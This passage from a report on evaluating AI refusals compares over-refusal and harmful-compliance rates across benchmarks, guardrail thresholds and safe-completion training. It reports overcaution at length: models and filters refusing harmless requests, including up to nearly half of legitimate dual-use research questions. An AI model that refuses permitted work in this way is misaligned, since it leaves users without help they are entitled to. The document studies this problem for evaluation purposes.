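| Refusal rate over all requests | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| **Harmful requests answered** | **10%** | **40%** | **2%** |
| **Boundary requests refused** | **10%** | **35%** | **45%** |

A and B have the same overall refusal rate, but A is better in every respect. The developer should report the two numbers in bold together and keep ordinary requests out of the second, because they can hide false refusals. Including them lowers C's false refusal rate from 45% to 12% (94 of 800), and adding more ordinary requests to the test would lower it further.

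The choice between A and C depends on how the developer weighs the two errors, as it does for filters. In this test, C prevents 16 more harmful answers than A but makes 74 more false refusals, so C is better if a harmful answer is more than 4.6 times as bad as a false refusal. Real traffic has a different mix of requests. If a million requests included 1,000 harmful and 10,000 boundary ones, C would prevent 80 more harmful answers than A but make about 10,100 more false refusals, so a harmful answer would have to be more than about 126 times as bad for C to be better. About two thirds of those false refusals would be of ordinary requests, even though C refuses fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. The developer therefore needs a separate, large test of ordinary requests before release.

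### False refusals in current models

Some older benchmarks are now too easy to reveal much over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the results of sending thousands of benchmark requests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer benchmark. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low or a high refusal rate, depending on the benchmark. Some requests in FalseReject may not be entirely harmless, in which case part of the gap is not over-refusal.

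False refusals can also come from a guardrail classifier rather than the model. On the hard version of OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that sound toxic, Jordan found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. Better post-training data could have fixed only about a quarter of these refusals. The rest required a change to the classifier's training data or threshold.

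Models can over-refuse more in settings that their training data covers poorly. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-capable models on harmless requests that seemed harmful. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. All the models refused fewer when they also received a written description of the background.

More context can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models over-refused more when the prompt described work in criminal law. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which stating that the user had authorisation increased refusals. Models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to get past safety rules. Boundary examples should therefore include prompts from professionals who truthfully explain why they are asking.

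### Tiers of biological risk

For hazardous biology, a developer needs to know which requests a model refuses as well as how many. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, published the full benchmark behind SecureBio's three tiers in July 2026. Fifteen experts wrote the prompts:

- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts)** covers the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as ways of evading the screening of DNA orders. The team also wants developers to remove this material from pretraining data.
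- **Biomedical dual-use research (149 prompts)**, the tier for verified researchers, covers subjects such as general methods of virus engineering.
- **Related biology (144 prompts)** covers harmless subjects, including general or widely known facts about dangerous ones.

The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. The next table shows results for some of these models. It combines the first two tiers because the models had no information about who was asking.

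| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The strictest models also over-refused the most, but the size of the trade-off varied. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many risky prompts as Sonnet 4.6 and answered at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2 July, it refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, and its score on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two points. Almost all the refusals now came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had before. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 had become more permissive since the first test, so refusal rates should be reported with the date of the test.

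The mistakes were concentrated in a few subjects, so developers can target them. Most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were about subjects close to the boundary, where more boundary examples should help. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. More refusals on other themes would probably do little to close this gap.

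The scores measure only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would help an attacker. The test also left out jailbreaks and long conversations. Combining the top two tiers hides how a model treats the second, which matters to a company with verified users.

### Why a bare refusal rate misleads

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examined biology assistants built from a commercial model and an additional filter. One test used 47 matched sets, each with a dual-use question and a harmless one on the same topic. The assistant that combined Claude Opus 4.5 with a filter based on wording refused all 47 dual-use questions, but it also refused 21 of the 47 harmless ones.

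Mahato therefore calculates selectivity:

selectivity = share of dual-use questions blocked − share of harmless questions blocked.

Selectivity here was 100% − 44.7%, or 55.3 percentage points. The filter contributed none of it, because Anthropic's service made every refusal before the filter could act. Replacing the filter with a Gemini model as moderator blocked two more harmless questions and lowered selectivity to 51.1 points. Someone who looked only at the assistant's final responses would have credited either filter with stopping every dual-use question.

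In a second test, with 104 new pairs of questions, Anthropic's service blocked 92 of the questions it was supposed to refuse and 31 of the harmless ones. The wording filter caught three more questions that should have been refused and blocked no more harmless ones. The Gemini moderator caught no additional ones and blocked 11 more harmless questions, though this may overstate its faults because the study counted badly formatted output against it. A later filter can't restore an answer that the provider has already refused, so a company that builds on someone else's model inherits that model's over-refusal.

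The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on which harmless questions the test includes. With the same wording filter, the Opus assistant blocked none of the ordinary laboratory research tasks but 45% of the harmless questions matched to dual-use ones. A company that tested only on ordinary tasks could report that its assistant never interferes with research, even though a virologist could find that it refuses nearly half the time.

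### Choosing a guardrail's threshold

The choice of harmful test requests matters just as much. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tests Jev, a model that returns the probability that a request is harmful. The researchers placed Jev in front of a small language model and varied the threshold at which it blocked requests. They used AdvBench, a common benchmark of 520 harmful requests, and the harmful and harmless parts of *XSTest*.

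| Threshold | AdvBench requests answered | Harder harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | about 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 let through only about two more AdvBench requests, but it nearly doubled the share of harder requests that got an answer. AdvBench requests tend to be openly harmful, and Jev gave them an average score of 0.98. The harder ones averaged 0.87, which is why many more of them fell below the higher threshold. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the higher threshold reduced over-refusal while letting through almost no additional harmful requests.

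The researchers also tried a more complicated design that blocked requests with high scores, admitted those with low scores, and had Jev check the model's answers to the rest. At its original settings, it refused 4.0% of harmless requests, the same share as the single threshold of 0.765, but it answered 18.5% of the harder harmful ones, compared with 14.5% for the single threshold. The check on answers stopped seven responses to harmful requests and six to harmless ones. After tuning, the design did slightly better than a single threshold, but not on the requests the researchers had held back for testing.

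A tuned threshold can also be unreliable. The researchers chose one that refused at most 10% of harmless requests in one part of the data, but it refused 14% of the held-back harmless requests. A few hundred harmless examples are too few to set a threshold precisely. The researchers also counted any response other than a refusal as an answer, and when one of them read 40 supposedly harmful answers, six were safe. A developer should also compare refusal rates across groups and dialects, since guardrails flag text about some groups more often than others.

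### Partial answers

A developer can also teach a model to answer part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-5. If a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on a guess about the user's intent. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, gave full figures when asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 left the figures out even when the request sounded innocent, and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

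The training examples show three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests in full, gives general information without working details when a subject is restricted, and otherwise refuses with a reason and safer alternatives. In a second stage, the model generates its own responses and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and offering useful alternatives counts toward helpfulness. Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1.0, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. If the question were harmless, the detailed answer would score 1.0 on both and earn the highest reward.

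OpenAI also had to change its harm definition. Its rule on wrongdoing used to depend on whether a request sought instructions, and now depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A general overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable under the new rule, but a detailed guide isn't. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

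To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 real requests about illicit behaviour, and could call a tie on helpfulness.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
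|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Trained to give safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two matched models were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The newer production model, GPT-5 Thinking, also made less serious mistakes than o3. A grading model rated 14.7% of its unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

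The gain in helpfulness comes partly from better refusals. On the four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3. The largest gain in the matched comparison, more than a full point, was on malicious requests, which the model should not fulfill. A partial answer can be a mild form of over-refusal. A licensed firework technician would have got the figures from o3 but not from GPT-5, and a test that records only refusals might miss this loss.

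Partial answers are also harder to check than refusals. Mahato tested whether three families of language models could tell if an edit had made a biology answer more or less operational. Their accuracy was between 36% and 59%, below the required 90%. In a later experiment, asking about one criterion at a time improved accuracy, as did using a few fixed grades instead of a continuous score. A developer who trains a model to give partial answers should still have experts read a sample and judge how much useful detail remains.
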